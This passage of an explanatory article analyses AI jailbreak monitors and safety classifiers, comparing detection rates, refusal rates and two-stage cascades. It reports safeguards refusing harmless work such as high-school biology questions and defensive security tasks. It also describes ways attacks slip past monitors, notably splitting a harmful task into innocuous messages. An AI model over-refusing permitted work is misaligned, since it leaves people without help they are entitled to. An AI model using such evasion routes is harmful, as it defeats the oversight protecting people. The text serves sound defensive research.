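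Sudden changes were a bigger problem for the self-trained detector, which caught only 12% of prompts with machine-made garbled suffixes and 9% of those from AutoDAN, another automated attack. A perplexity filter would probably have caught most of the garbled suffixes, so an anomaly score can still be useful alongside a trained classifier.

The paper's other method, active monitoring, detects a jailbreak by its effect. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer, a language model separates the harmful question from the text around it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful questions into the same text and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The method caught 59% of the garbled prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN ones, and raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary benign prompts.

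An alarm from this method is much more specific than an anomaly score, because random typing or a question in Faroese should rarely unlock harmful answers to ten other questions. But the method doesn't detect invented answers, and it misses any attack whose harmful reply gets past the initial check.

### Refusal rates of deployed safeguards

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about which content to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system tested on live traffic in December 2025. These figures include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, so the rate of false alarms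 should be lower.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but they also rebuilt a version of the earlier system, which refused only 0.073%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from differences in traffic or settings. The other designs they tested show that fewer refusals don't necessarily mean weaker protection:

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
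|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One check on prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one discovery is too few to rank it confidently above the two before it.

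Those classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked a wider range of requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were correct.

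Many of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against missing harmful ones. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

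Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. By August, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Similarly, T3, the detector fitted to safe prompts, accepted safe prompts that look harmful only after its developers refitted it to thousands of them. Both reductions in false alarms required someone to specify or collect the legitimate requests that the monitor had been wrongly flagging.

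Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive by changing the response. On most interfaces, it sends flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model and tells the user about the switch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on one test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of the performance lost by switching.

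### Who receives the false alarms

The average false-alarm rate can be low even if some people encounter false alarms constantly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June 2026, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Its safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
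| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects and doesn't describe ordinary traffic, but a biology student would have found the model almost unusable for coursework. In the coding tool used for the test, blocked questions also got an error message instead of an answer from the weaker model.

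The August update helped students and health professionals more than researchers. Anthropic still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Security researchers have a similar problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The probe flagged 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security.

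This difference was partly a choice. When they set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of the rate on harmless security questions, and ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Even so, if one request in 1,000 is an attack, these weights make a missed attack about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 999 opportunities for a false alarm for each opportunity to miss an attack. With that ratio, the invented monitor should use threshold 3 instead of 2.

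Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes penetration testing and bug bounties, in which people look for weaknesses with permission. An intruder could make the same request, and the text may not show whether the sender has permission. The classifiers should allow debugging, log analysis and responding to a break-in, so any block there is a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5.

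Anthropic offers vetted biologists and security professionals versions with fewer restrictions. The vetting supplies information about the sender that the text lacks.

There is less evidence about speakers of less common languages. The clearest is NVIDIA's warning that its perplexity filter produces many more false alarms on non-English text. The overall refusal rates above don't show whether trained classifiers have the same problem. If 1% of requests were in less common languages, and a safeguard refused 5% of those requests and no others, its overall refusal rate would be 0.05%, the same as the figure for Anthropic's newer system.

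### The merged alarm as a first stage

A merged alarm may still be useful if its only role is to select messages for closer examination. It then doesn't have to distinguish between the conditions, and a false alarm leads to one extra check instead of a refusal.

In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computation. The system combines the two scores and refuses 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges end in a refusal. Its safeguards take 3.5% of the computation that the rebuilt earlier version needed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends probes as initial filters that need little computation.

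Using two stages works well if their errors are independent. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI systems for penetration testing, points out that the stages' detection rates then multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. Suppose the second stage catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The table shows the results for the invented million requests, with the merged alarm at threshold 2 as the first stage.

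| Arrangement | Expensive checks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged alarm only | 0 | 500 | 47,950 | 1% |
| Expensive check on everything | 1,000,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Merged alarm, then expensive check | 48,450 | 475 | 480 | 50% |

Running the resource-intensive check only on inputs that the merged alarm flags takes 95% fewer of these checks than checking everything, and produces 95% fewer false alarms. It also catches only half as many attacks, because the 500 attacks that the alarm doesn't flag never reach the second check. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which pairs a scanner for software flaws with a language model, similarly notes that the pair can't detect more than the scanner does.

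Lowering the first threshold would not solve this. To flag 95% of attacks, the invented monitor would have to flag about 90% of all traffic, because half of the attacks score like ordinary requests. If it escalated 5.5% of traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does, it would catch only about 51% of attacks. Their probe can do better because they trained it on labelled examples of the harm. Their system's success is therefore good evidence for two-stage monitoring, but not for using a general anomaly score as the first stage.

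The second stage also needs information that the first lacks. *Agentic Security* shows that the second stage's benefit disappears if it repeats the first stage's errors, and warns that two prompts to the same model may do this. A perplexity filter might flag a Faroese question because its scoring model is poor at Faroese. If the second model is no better, it may misjudge the question too. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers.

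Whether the first stage can make the final decision also matters. In Kramár and colleagues' two-stage design, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides in between. Using the language model for about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either one alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Letting the probe decide alone at high scores is reasonable if it was trained on attacks. With a merged anomaly score, the highest scores would go to nonsense about 20 times as often as to attacks, and the system would block all of that nonsense without having the language model check it.

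For the other conditions, the second stage would have to identify which one triggered the alarm, because the first stage did not. A check for harmful content could let the Faroese question through, but it would also pass random typing without asking the user to rephrase, and an invented birthday without checking the date. Even a perfect fact-checker would catch only 1,590 of the 10,000 confabulations in the example, because the first stage would not flag the rest. Semantic entropy would be a better first stage for confabulations, but it would still pass errors that the model repeats with confidence.

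Attackers can also spread a request out so that no part of it looks suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks on the earlier classifiers in which the prompt and the answer each seemed harmless alone. Checking them together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities.

Splitting a task across several messages is harder to detect. For the Fable 5.1 system card, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards and reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of them, the testers divided the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. They did not obtain a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But if every message looks ordinary, a first stage that scores messages one at a time won't escalate any of them.
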